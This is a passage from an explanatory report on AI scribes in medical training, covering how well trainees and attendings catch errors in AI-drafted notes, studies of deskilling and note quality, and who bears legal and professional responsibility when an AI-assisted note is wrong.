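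In one later study described by Sánchez, readers' accuracy fell when the AI missed a cancer. In another, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a language model. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study in which medical students identified errors with only 56% accuracy, even after learning to evaluate AI output.

These studies concern AI advice and answers in general, so they do not show how well a trainee would review an AI draft about a visit they had just attended. But they suggest that a general lesson on the risks of AI may not be enough.

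### Nobody has tested trainees on the notes they sign

*From authoring to editing* reports that, as of October 2026, no study had measured whether trainees catch the errors in notes they sign, or whether those notes are accurate. No later study appears to have done so by early December. A trial with first-year students, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, scored the quality of notes they revised with an AI note beside them, which is a different measure from accuracy or error detection.

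It isn't clear how well trainees would catch errors in AI drafts. They have often heard more of the visit than the attending, but they know less medicine and may not realize that a missing detail matters.

*From authoring to editing* recommends teaching with simulated visits that contain planted errors. The same visits could test how well trainees judge their own reviews. Trainees would rate their confidence in their review, then compare that rating with the share of errors they found. A resident who felt sure of catching every error but found only half would learn more from that comparison than from a lecture.

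### How much does a second reviewer add?

A trainee's note normally has two reviewers, the trainee and the attending. A calculation shows when two reviewers will catch most of the errors that one would miss.

At the UC Davis rate, about 53 of every 1,000 drafts contain a potentially serious error. Using 54 keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers. Suppose that the trainee catches a third of the errors, like the physicians in the message experiment. The number of faulty notes left is then:

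54 × 2/3 = 36

If the attending also catches a third, and is no more likely to miss an error because the trainee missed it, the attending finds 12 of the remaining 36:

54 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 24

This is the best case for two people who read equally well, and it still leaves 24 seriously wrong notes per 1,000.

In practice, the attending is likely to miss many of the same errors. Suppose half of the 54 errors can't be detected by reading the note, for example because it omits a medicine that the trainee has forgotten and the attending never heard about. Both reviewers miss all 27 of these. To catch a third of the errors overall, the trainee must find two-thirds of the other 27, which is 18, leaving 9. The attending then finds two-thirds of those 9, so the second review removes only 6 errors instead of 12. That leaves 30 errors, made up of 3 that could have been detected from the note and the 27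 that couldn't.

| What the attending does | Serious errors after the trainee's review | Serious errors after the attending's review |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the note and misses errors independently of the trainee | 36 | 24 |
| Reads the note but can't detect the same half of the errors | 36 | 30 |
| Reads the note and misses everything the trainee missed | 36 | 36 |
| Also asks the patient or searches the transcript, and finds two-thirds of all remaining errors | 36 | 12 |

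Adding more readers would not solve the problem. In the second case, having a third, fourth and fifth person read the same note could not bring the total below 27.

The numbers are only illustrative, because the catch rate was measured on messages and no published study seems to have followed AI drafts through two human reviewers. The starting figure could also be too low, since the UC Davis physicians could only rate errors they noticed. If the calculation starts instead with the 313 faulty notes per 1,000 that Fox and colleagues found, 209 faulty notes remain after one reviewer and 139 after two independent reviewers, though not all of the errors are serious.

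The last row of the table assumes that the attending can detect the hidden errors as well as the visible ones, which may be optimistic. Even so, an attending with time for only one extra check would usually do better asking the patient about medicines and allergies than rereading the draft.

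## Does AI note-writing keep trainees from learning to reason?

Many schools and programs delay trainees' use of AI scribes because they believe doctors learn to reason partly by writing notes. The belief is plausible, but no published study has measured whether trainees who use a scribe end up reasoning worse than those who don't. In the first trial of scribes for student notes, seeing an AI draft barely changed the quality of students' notes, but the students had already written their own note before they saw the draft. Studies of residents have mostly measured workload and time, and those results favor scribes.

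### What writing a note makes a trainee do

Suppose a resident sees a woman who has been tired for three weeks. She mentions poor sleep, a new job, heavy periods, a vegetarian diet and a sister with thyroid disease. To write the note, the resident has to choose the facts that matter and put them in order. Opening with the periods and the diet suggests iron deficiency, while starting with the sister suggests a thyroid problem. The resident then has to justify the plan. A resident who can't finish the sentence "anemia is most likely because" learns that they forgot to ask something or don't know enough about anemia.

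An AI draft already organizes the facts, so a resident can confirm that every sentence is true without deciding which ones matter. *From authoring to editing* bases its argument on this difference between checking a note and writing one. It cites the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. It also argues that writing takes slow, effortful thinking, whereas a fluent draft makes it easy to accept the text quickly.

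The 1978 experiments behind the generation effect tested memory for words, so applying it to diagnosis is an inference that nobody has tested with scribes. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* makes a similar argument based on "desirable difficulties", which make a task harder now but deepen understanding, but says the long-term effect of scribes is unclear.

Much of the work of writing a note, such as retyping a medication list, is not a desirable difficulty because it doesn't teach trainees to reason. Trainees without AI also take shortcuts, such as copying yesterday's note and changing a few numbers, which is why Northwestern had a copy-paste rule before it had one on AI. Trainees also reason when they present a patient to the attending. An AI scribe would probably do the most harm to a trainee who would otherwise have written a careful assessment and whom nobody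 asks to explain it aloud.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning it wrong

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. An example of deskilling is a third-year resident who once wrote good assessments but struggles to write one after ten months of editing AI drafts. An example of never-skilling is a student who has only edited drafts and so never learns to choose which facts belong in a history.

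Mis-skilling means learning something wrong from the AI. If an AI scribe regularly leaves out how long a symptom has lasted, a student may come to think duration doesn't belong in the note.

A residency program can detect deskilling by comparing a resident's unaided notes with earlier ones. Never-skilling is harder to detect because the resident has no earlier, better notes, so the program would have to compare its residents with others who trained without AI.

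Experience does not fully protect anyone, because a doctor with long general experience may still know little about a particular presentation, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out. A senior resident who is comfortable with heart failure may never have seen adrenal failure, and would approach an AI draft about it much as a beginner would. Rules that base permission to use AI only on year of training don't account for these gaps.

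### The Yale trial with first-year students

In May 2025, all 104 first-year students at Yale School of Medicine took a practical exam with actors as patients. Each student took a full history and did a full examination in two 45-minute stations, then had 48 hours to write a note on the second patient. They had to submit the note, but its quality didn't affect their result. Before the exam, they had learned note-writing from a nine-minute video, a short handout and at least two practice notes with feedback.

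*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) examines what students do with an AI draft. A commercial scribe produced drafts from the exam recordings. After submitting their own notes, 47 volunteers received the draft for the same patient and had another 48 hours to write a second version, using whatever they found useful in the draft.

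Eight fourth-year students rated ten parts of each note, such as the history, assessment and plan. They gave each part 100 points if it was fully acceptable, 50 if partially acceptable and 0 if unacceptable or missing. The same rater scored both versions of a student's note without knowing they were a pair.

The quality of the notes barely changed. The volunteers' original notes were already good, with median scores above 80 on nine of the ten parts. The average score for the assessment, where a student's reasoning is most visible, went from 79.3 to 78.7. The average for the plan fell from 81.9 to 76.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

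The largest drop was in the chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came. Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Full credit required the duration of the symptom, which only 8 of the 47 AI drafts gave in that line. Some students apparently shortened their own wording to match the draft, which Talwalkar and colleagues see as a sign of automation bias. But they tested ten parts without correcting for the number of tests. If the parts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The drop is still more likely to be real than it would be judged on the statistics alone, because the missing durations could help explain it.

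Weaker and stronger students seemed to respond differently. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest original scores improved, while eight of the 12 with the highest declined. Five of the 47 students lost at least 20 points. This could mean that AI drafts help weak writers and hurt strong ones, and Talwalkar and colleagues note that economists have found a similar pattern with generative AI in other work.

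Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose a rater would give the same note 70 points on one day and 80 on another. Notes that get the lower score first are more likely to land in the bottom group, and on average they will score higher the second time even if nothing in them has changed. The reverse happens in the top group. Strong students also had little room to improve, because a note that scores 98 can gain only 2 points but lose many more.

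The trial also had no group that revised their notes without an AI draft, because the other 57 students wrote only one version. Some of the weaker students might have improved just by rereading their work with more time, so the result doesn't show that the scribe helped them.

The order of the steps also limits the findings. Talwalkar and colleagues had students commit to their own note before seeing the AI draft, a method called cognitive forcing, so the students had already done their own selecting, ordering and justifying. The trial did not test what happens when the AI draft comes first, as it usually does in a clinic. It also measured the students' notes but not what they learned, since it did not have them write another unaided note weeks later.

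Two-thirds of the students thought the AI note would help as a first draft, but 55% said it left out important details. About a fifth (10 of 47) agreed that regular use might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note.

### What residents gain

Residents have more to gain from an AI scribe than students do, because they write many more notes and have less time for each. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes on Trainee Documentation Burden* (Wright, Kanaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month pilot at Yale in which 47 trainees had access to a scribe and 43 used it. Before and after the pilot, the trainees filled in the NASA Task Load Index, which scores workload from 0 to 100 using questions about mental demand, effort and frustration. The average score for writing notes fell from 56.3 to 43.3.

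But the trainees did not work measurably faster. The median time per note rose by 0.4 minutes, which was not significant. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study in a network of emergency departments, suggests one reason work might feel easier without taking less time. A scribe removes much of the composing and typing, but the clinician has to watch for subtle errors instead. People may also report less strain because they expect a tool to help, and the Yale pilot had no comparison group.

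The internal medicine pilot described in *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* collected the views of residents and faculty. Its 48 residents produced nearly 1,000 notes with a scribe over six months. That is about 21 notes each, which is probably too few to change how a resident learns. The researchers warned that trainees could become "passive editors rather than active authors of care" and proposed seven guardrails, linked to the core competencies that ACGME expects of all residents. These include mastering documentation before using a scribe, editing every draft, and using transcripts for feedback. For example, an attending who was not in the room could read how a resident asked about chest pain and discuss it with them.

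The largest time savings come from a five-center study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). They include the 94 minutes for residents that *From authoring to editing* cites. The study compared changes in time use among clinicians who got a scribe with changes among clinicians who did not have one.

| Estimated change with a scribe (95% confidence interval) | All clinicians | Residents |
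|---|---|---|
| Documentation time per 8 scheduled patient hours | 16.0 minutes less (13.7 to 18.3) | 94.4 minutes less (67.3 to 121.6) |
| Total EHR time per 8 scheduled patient hours | 13.4 minutes less (9.1 to 17.7) | 113.9 minutes less (74.1 to 153.6) |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more (0.17 to 0.81) | 2.56 more (1.56 to 3.56) |

*From authoring to editing* compares the 94 minutes of documentation time that residents saved with the total EHR time that all clinicians saved. For documentation alone, all clinicians saved 16 minutes, so residents saved about six times as much, rather than nearly seven times.

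The more serious problem is that only 37 residents had a scribe and 633 did not. At four of the five centers, eligible physicians chose whether to adopt one, so the 37 may have been unusually keen to use one or unusually slow at writing notes. Before adoption, they spent 6.2 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, while the other residents spent about 5. The study also counted fellows with the attendings.

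In the raw averages, documentation time fell by 1.25 hours among residents with a scribe and hardly changed among the others, which supports the saving. The result for total EHR time is less clear, because the raw averages fell by 1.71 hours among residents with a scribe and by 1.92 hours among those without. The large saving in total EHR time appears only after statistical adjustment. The raw comparison is crude, since its "after" period starts when the first clinician at each center got a scribe, but a result that depends this much on the statistical model needs confirmation.

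The savings are also measured per eight hours of scheduled clinic, which is more than many residents have in a day. A resident with one four-hour clinic a week would save about 47 minutes that week. Whether this helps residents learn depends on what they do with the time. Residents with scribes saw more patients, which could mean more experience or just more work. Rotenstein and colleagues say the effect on residents' learning is unknown, and their most reliable estimates cover only the first five months of use.

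### The case for writing first

The best reason to delay trainees' use of AI scribes is that reviewing a draft takes clinical knowledge. A student who doesn't know that heavy periods can cause anemia won't see a problem with a draft that mentions them only in the last line. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. If trainees build their knowledge partly by writing, then writing their own notes before using a scribe also prepares them to review its drafts.

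Introducing trainees to AI scribes too late is probably easier to correct than introducing them too early. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, gave ten first-year doctors in Ireland a 10-minute demonstration of a scribe before simulated ward rounds, and the doctors found it easy to use. Learning to review its drafts well would take longer. But nobody knows how long it would take to teach independent note-writing to a resident who has edited AI drafts for three years.

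*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting AI in patient care until trainees have basic clinical competence. It refers to growing evidence that learners gain shallower knowledge with AI tools than when they direct their own study, although that evidence is about AI tools in general. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation* would let trainees use AI scribes only after their own notes show they are ready. Supervisors would decide this through an entrustment decision, a formal judgment that the trainee can do the task without help.

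*The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* recommends that students write notes without AI by default. They would see AI drafts only after showing competence, and only to compare them with their own work. Trainees at every level would write their assessment and plan before opening a draft. One of the paper's three authors lists an affiliation with Suki, an AI scribe company, so commercial interest does not explain these cautious recommendations.

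A BMJ journal article on generative AI in medical education describes loss of skills as the most worrying of six risks. Fares Alahdab, one of its authors, says in ACDIS's *AI overuse undermines young doctors' critical thinking, study finds* that a warning sign is when a student can't explain a diagnosis or treatment plan in their own words without first consulting the AI. Despite the ACDIS headline, the journal article analyzes possible risks and did not test young doctors' thinking.

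Nobody has established how much trainees should write on their own before using AI, which weakens the case for making them wait. Queen's chose 12 months of residency, but no study shows that 12 is better than 6 or 24.

### The case for teaching review early

Trainees will eventually work with AI scribes, and they do not learn to review a draft by waiting. A resident who first gets a scribe in month 13, without any instruction, may be no better prepared than a student to catch its omissions, and the resident's notes already affect patients.

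*From authoring to editing* looked at public materials from the 25 US medical schools with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, as of May 2026. Two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two had pilots. None of the curricula explicitly covered AI scribes.

Restricting trainees' use of AI to protect them could leave them unprepared. Medical schools made a similar mistake when hospitals adopted electronic health records (EHRs), largely restricting students' access because of concerns about billing, note quality and safety. The American Medical Association later called for structured training after observing that first-year residents were poorly prepared. The comparison is imperfect because a student kept away from the EHR could still practice writing notes on paper, while a student with an AI scribe may practice writing less.

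Early exposure might even improve reasoning. A student could write a note, compare it with the AI draft and discuss the differences with a teacher. If the student had put the heavy periods first and the draft had put the new job first, the student and teacher could discuss which order fits the likely diagnosis. A scribe can also help a student learn by producing feedback, without drafting the student's note. Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*.

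Supervisors may teach more when they have less to type. KevinMD's *How AI scribes can rescue clinical education from burnout* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that students learn when a doctor explains why one diagnosis is more likely than another, and that this is the first thing overloaded doctors stop doing. The Irish doctors also expected a benefit, because their teams leave much unsaid on rounds and a scribe would require them to say their findings and decisions aloud.

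Most of these benefits are still predictions, and the same interviews suggest how they could fail to appear. One doctor imagined a colleague checking and printing all the AI notes so that the others could get on with urgent jobs. The others would then neither write nor review notes.

Some teachers have started early. *Chart Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes a three-part pilot for first-year physician assistant students that begins with a 10-minute online module.

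The two positions can be combined by having students practice finding errors in AI drafts from simulated visits while they continue to write their real notes unaided. The main disagreement is over whether trainees should work from AI-drafted notes on their own patients before they can write a sound note alone. For now, having them write at least the assessment and plan first seems the safest choice, since the Yale students did this and their reasoning scores held up. This uses up some of the time that the scribe was supposed to save.

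### Four skills and "AI-off" exercises

*From authoring to editing*, published in October 2026, divides reviewing AI drafts into four skills and proposes a way to teach and measure each.

| Skill | When to teach it | Exercise | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Before clerkships, then during them | Correct a draft with planted errors after a simulated visit | Errors found and corrected, by type |
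| Clinical reconciliation | Clerkships and residency | Fix a draft that is factually right but stresses the wrong things, and explain the changes | Quality of the explanation and agreement with a reference note |
| Independent generation | Clerkships through residency | Write a full note with the AI off | Faculty scores over time |
| Trust calibration | After clerkships and early in residency | Decide whether to use, edit or override drafts of easy and difficult visits | Agreement with experts, and confidence compared with errors found |

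Clinical reconciliation is the hardest to picture. For the tired woman in the example, a draft might open with her new job and poor sleep and mention her periods at the end. Every statement would be true, but the next doctor would probably attribute her tiredness to stress. To correct the draft, the resident has to know what they were thinking during the visit and why.

The "AI-off" exercises are meant to preserve trainees' ability to write notes on their own. After a standardized visit, the trainee writes a full history and physical or a progress note without AI, and faculty score it with the same criteria each time. The framework recommends spreading these exercises across training rather than holding them in one block. Residents also need this skill when the scribe is down or a patient refuses it.

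A series of notes written without AI could reveal deskilling early. If a resident scores 85 before getting an AI scribe and 70 a year later, the program has a reason to intervene, though one low score might be due to chance. The exercises can't protect a skill the trainee never had, and the framework assumes trainees have already learned to write independently. Yet it introduces error detection before clerkships, when most students have written only a few notes. Exercises with simple planted errors may be suitable at that stage, but the framework doesn't specify when students are ready to review drafts of real visits.

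Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole. Scoring notes written with the AI off takes faculty time, and not every program has a simulation center. Trust calibration will also need regular updates. If AI scribes become much more accurate, teachers may have to warn residents against rejecting good drafts as well as accepting bad ones.

### The comparison that would decide it

Researchers would need to follow trainees who start using scribes at different times to choose between the two positions. They could randomly assign residency clinics to three groups. One group would have first-year residents write every note unaided before giving them scribes and training in reviewing the notes. A second would provide both from the first month. A third would provide scribes without the training, to show how much the training matters.

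After two years, all the residents would take the same two tests. In the first, they would see new simulated patients, write notes with the AI off and explain their reasoning. In the second, they would review AI drafts with planted errors. Comparing the residents' everyday notes would not be enough, because an AI scribe can make the notes of a weak reasoner look good.

Randomizing whole clinics would be better than randomizing individual residents, who share supervisors and pick up each other's habits. Talwalkar and colleagues also call for a direct comparison of AI-first and human-first writing, and for several measurements before the scribe is introduced, which would reduce the problem of regression to the mean. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* suggests crossover trials, among other designs, in which each trainee works both with and without a scribe. Crossover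 trials suit studies of workload but are a poor fit for studies of learning, because residents can't unlearn in the second half what they learned in the first.

If the residents who started early reasoned just as well without AI and caught more errors, programs would have little reason to wait. The delay would be justified if the residents who started late reasoned better and soon caught up at finding errors. A split result would be the hardest to act on. If one group reasoned better without AI and the other was better at finding errors, programs would have to decide how much of each skill their graduates need.

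## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted note is wrong?

The doctor who signs an AI-assisted note is usually responsible for it, no matter who or what drafted it. The hospital may also owe the patient compensation, the school may discipline the student, and the company that made the AI scribe may be liable for a faulty product, although such companies often try to exclude this liability in their contracts. No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an error in an AI draft injured a patient, so lawyers must predict outcomes from older law on doctors, trainees and hospitals.

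### A missed penicillin allergy

Suppose a man comes to a US teaching hospital with an infected leg. He tells a medical student that penicillin once made his throat swell. The hospital's AI scribe leaves this out of the draft note, and the student doesn't notice. The resident arrives later, edits the note and doesn't ask about allergies. The attending examines the leg, agrees with the plan and signs. The man has never been to this hospital, so the allergy list in the EHR is blank and no warning appears when the resident orders a penicillin. He has a severe reaction to the first dose and spends two days in intensive care before he recovers.

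Like the two trainees and the attending, the pharmacist and the nurse could have prevented this. A pharmacist should question a blank allergy list, and the nurse who gives the drug should check with the patient. A real investigation would include them too.

The error could lead to five separate inquiries, and a person cleared in one may still be in trouble in another.

| Kind of responsibility | Who judges it | What they would ask | Possible result |
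|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | State medical board | Did a licensed doctor keep adequate records and practice safely? | Reprimand, conditions on the license or loss of it |
| Civil (malpractice) | Court, or the insurers who settle | Did careless treatment injure the patient? | Compensation |
| Payment | Medicare and the US Justice Department | Did anyone knowingly submit a false bill? | Repayment, damages and penalties |
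| Employment or academic | Hospital, residency program or school | Did this person break a rule or perform below the expected standard? | Retraining, remediation or dismissal |
| Vendor's contract or product liability | Court or arbitrator | Did the company break its contract or sell a defective product? | Payment to the hospital or the patient |

### How malpractice law treats trainees and supervisors

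A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and injured them as a result. When the claim involves an AI-generated note, proving this requires a "narrow chain of events," according to *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts. The AI has to make a clinically significant error, the physician has to miss it, the note has to fall below the standard of care, and the error has to harm the patient. Most errors in AI drafts will never lead to a lawsuit because at least one of these conditions won't be met.

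In the allergy case the chain holds, and the man's lawyer might hardly need to mention AI. Doctors have to check for allergies before they prescribe penicillin, whether or not they use a scribe, so the faulty draft would explain the mistake but not excuse it. Causation is also simple, because the man would probably have mentioned his allergy to anyone who asked. Causation would be much harder to prove if the scribe had left out a vague remark about tiredness that turned out months later to matter.

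US courts disagree on how much skill to expect from a resident. In Centman v. Cobb (1991), an Indiana appeals court held first-year residents to the same standard as fully licensed physicians. In Jistarri v. Nappi (1988), a Pennsylvania appeals court expected more of an orthopedic resident than of a general practitioner, but less than of a fully trained orthopedic specialist. The difference would hardly matter if the resident had missed a penicillin allergy, which any doctor should ask about, but it would matter if the resident had missed a rare disease.

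When an insurer makes a malpractice payment on a resident's behalf, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals and licensing boards consult. The hospital's insurance usually pays, but the resident's later employers can still see the report.

A student cannot prescribe and works under someone else's license. Patients can sue students, but there is little case law on the standard a student has to meet, and the supervisor and hospital are more obvious defendants. The school or hospital usually insures the student. Here the student's possible fault is not passing on the allergy, which only the student had heard about.

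The attending could be liable for their own treatment of the patient and also for careless supervision, which can apply even to a supervisor who never meets the patient. In Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital (1992), the North Carolina Supreme Court held that an on-call doctor who had agreed to supervise residents owed the residents' patients reasonable care in supervising. Some states also hold supervisors liable for a trainee's negligence if they controlled the trainee's work. In the allergy case, the attending's signature would help the patient show that the attending had accepted the history without checking a fact the treatment depended on.

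A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of residents it employs, and in many states it can also be liable for its own negligence. Medical Economics (2025) lists validating AI tools, training staff and auditing use among a hospital's duties. If other doctors had already complained that this scribe dropped allergies and the hospital had not warned anyone, the man would have a stronger claim against the hospital. State law may give public hospitals some protection, such as a limit on damages.

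English courts do not accept inexperience as a defense, but asking a senior colleague for help may be one. In the 1986 Court of Appeal case Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a senior colleague to check it, who missed the mistake. The court found the senior doctor negligent but not the junior, although the House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the error had caused the baby's injury. A trainee who tells the attending "I'm not sure the AI scribe got the allergies" has done something similar, but sending a note for routine sign-off probably isn't enough.

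In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains what the statement means for medicine. A doctor who doesn't understand a tool well enough will struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care. An NHS trust, which runs a group of public hospitals, is unlikely to escape a claim by blaming the software, because it cannot delegate its duty to its patients.

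### What has reached the courts

Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer quoted in the article, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such cases take a long time and some never become public. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also finds little case law on how to divide liability when AI contributes to an injury.

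The best-known lawsuits over AI scribes concern recording and privacy, and the patients who brought them don't need to show that a note was wrong. Patients have sued Sharp HealthCare, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, and Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services, according to Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026).

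In September 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement over accuracy claims with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized hospital patients' charts. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. The case did not concern an injured patient, and it shows that a state can use consumer protection law to act on a vendor's accuracy claims before a patient is harmed.

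Harm from a wrong note is also hard to document. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a 2026 study of online discussions, found no independently verified patient harm in its data. Anonymous posts could hardly have provided such proof, so the finding is little evidence of how often harm occurs. Some of the harm isn't medical. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) relays a Reddit post by a physician assistant who was a patient on medical leave. The AI-assisted notes in the patient's record gave wrong dates for the start of symptoms and described new problems as chronic. Other clinicians copied the errors, which caused problems with the patient's disability claim. Malpractice law offers little to someone in this position, because the treatment itself may have been fine.

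If the allergy case went to court, the recording would be the best evidence that the man had mentioned penicillin, but it might no longer exist. Quebec's medical regulator treats recordings and transcripts as drafting aids that doctors should destroy once the note is final, according to the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which defends doctors in legal disputes. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a US court has ruled that patients have no right to a clinic's scribe recordings as part of their records. A patient who sues can demand evidence by other means, but only if someone has kept it.

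An obvious AI error in a note can also hurt a doctor in a case about something else. In *The hidden liability of ambient AI* (Becker's ASC Review), a physician imagines a lawyer asking a doctor why a note says "427 years." The doctor blames the AI, and the lawyer asks what else in the note is untrue. The jury may then not believe the accurate parts either.

### What licensing bodies tell doctors

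In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises these boards but cannot bind them. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the FSMB calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. It warns doctors that they will probably have to answer for injuries caused by AI-written records they did not properly oversee. Boards already discipline doctors for inadequate records, which were the basis for 6% of all board actions from 2015 to 2019.

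In the allergy case, a board could investigate the attending and probably the resident, who holds a training license or a full one. It could not discipline the student, who has no license, or the vendor. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026) calls this gap a "dangerous discrepancy" because clinicians stay liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

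Canadian guidance uses similar wording. *Advice to the Profession*, from the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO), encourages doctors to use AI scribes and says they are "ultimately accountable" for that use. Doctors Manitoba reminds its members that they are responsible for a note whether they, an AI scribe or a human assistant drafted it, and tells them to double-check drafts by learners. Its guidance is unusual in mentioning AI scribes and learners together, but it doesn't discuss a learner's note that began as an AI draft.

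CMPA's *AI Scribes* (2023), revised in December 2025, warns doctors that a patient injured by an unreviewed error could sue or complain to the hospital, the regulator or a human rights body. The CMPA accepts that scribe companies might share responsibility, but notes that their terms often require physicians to take responsibility for every entry.

The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) divides responsibility more explicitly. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI, and holds the developers, employers or doctors who created, tested or updated a tool responsible for that work. The GMC can enforce this only against the professionals it regulates, not against software companies. According to HSJ (2026), the GMC received eight AI-related complaints about doctors in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, and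 took only two of the 2025 complaints to a full investigation.

Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, makes practitioners responsible for checking that an AI scribe's records are accurate and relevant. Its *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* also tells doctors to find out whether their insurance covers the AI tools they use. The New South Wales Health Professional Councils Authority uses the strictest wording. Its *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025) tells doctors, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records." *Lost in 'transcription'* (McDonald, 2026), an article from an Australian insurer, explains that a draft counts as reviewed and approved by the clinician once it enters the record. A doctor who hadn't read the draft before then could not later argue that it was only a draft.

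These statements mostly assume that one doctor sees the patient, uses the scribe and signs the note. In a teaching hospital, three different people may do these things. OHSU's residency policy fits that situation better because it gives supervising clinicians and trainees "shared responsibility" for the accuracy of AI-assisted work. If the man had been treated there, neither the resident nor the attending could have left the checking to the other.

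OHSU's policy divides responsibility only among the people who handle the note. It assigns none to the vendor or the hospital, although the hospital's AI Governance Committee decides which tools staff may use. It also doesn't specify how to divide responsibility when both doctors miss the same error. The policy would not bind a court, which would look at what each person did and might use the policy as evidence of what they should have done.

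### When a wrong note becomes a false claim

The missing allergy would probably not make the hospital's bill false. Medicare pays for the attending's part in the care, and the attending examined the man and decided on his treatment. The federal False Claims Act applies to people who knowingly submit false claims to the government or cause others to do so. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

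The risk is greater if the attending signs notes without opening them, or attests to taking part in visits they never joined. An AI draft could also add a diagnosis nobody considered, which might raise the amount billed. One such error is probably an honest mistake, but after a hundred of them and warnings from the billing office, a prosecutor could argue that the attending recklessly ignored the truth. No court seems to have decided how carefully a doctor has to read AI drafts to avoid this accusation.

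Teaching hospitals have paid large sums over how involved attendings were in residents' work. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania's physician practice agreed to pay about $30 million to settle federal allegations that included billing for attendings' services without evidence that the attendings were personally involved. The practice paid, rather than the trainees, because residents and students do not bill Medicare for their work.

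Software companies can be liable too. In 2017 the electronic health record company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million after the Justice Department alleged that it had misled the body certifying its software. According to the department, this caused doctors to submit false claims for government incentive payments. The alleged faults in the software included unreliable checks for drug interactions. The case depended on a federal certification program, so it would not automatically apply to an AI scribe that leaves an allergy out of a note.

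### What the hospital or school could do

The hospital and the school can act without waiting for a lawsuit or proving that the error injured anyone. In the allergy case, all three used an approved tool, so the main question would be how they reviewed the draft. OHSU would have required them to check it for completeness as well as hallucinations.

A fair inquiry would distinguish between a resident who read the draft closely but didn't notice that an allergy was missing, one who signed without reading it, and one who concealed that an AI scribe had written it. The first needs teaching, and the hospital may need a better process. The other two have broken a rule. If an honest mistake brings the same punishment as concealment, trainees will have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the hospital won't learn that its scribe omits allergies.

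A student could face a professionalism review at school and removal from the hospital placement. ACGME requires the institution to give residents due process before it suspends, dismisses or declines to promote them. The attending answers to the hospital under an employment contract or the medical staff rules.

### Why the vendor is hard to sue

Hospitals agree to a scribe company's terms when they buy the product, and individual doctors do so when they click "I agree". In the opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, the physician Silvertooth (2026) admits to having paid little attention to these agreements. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026), AI companies sometimes include clauses that limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform.

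The hospital's contract with the vendor generally wouldn't stop the man with the allergy from suing the vendor, because he never signed it. The contract would mainly affect whether the hospital could recover from the vendor what it had paid him. If the hospital had promised to cover the vendor's losses, it might have to pay the vendor's share as well as its own.

To win a claim directly against the vendor, the man would need to show that the scribe was defective or that the company was careless. US courts have not settled when software counts as a "product" under product liability law, which was written for physical goods. Regulators probably did not test this scribe before it was sold. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025) states that current AI transcription tools are not regulated medical devices under US law, and Ahpra describes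 a similar position in Australia.

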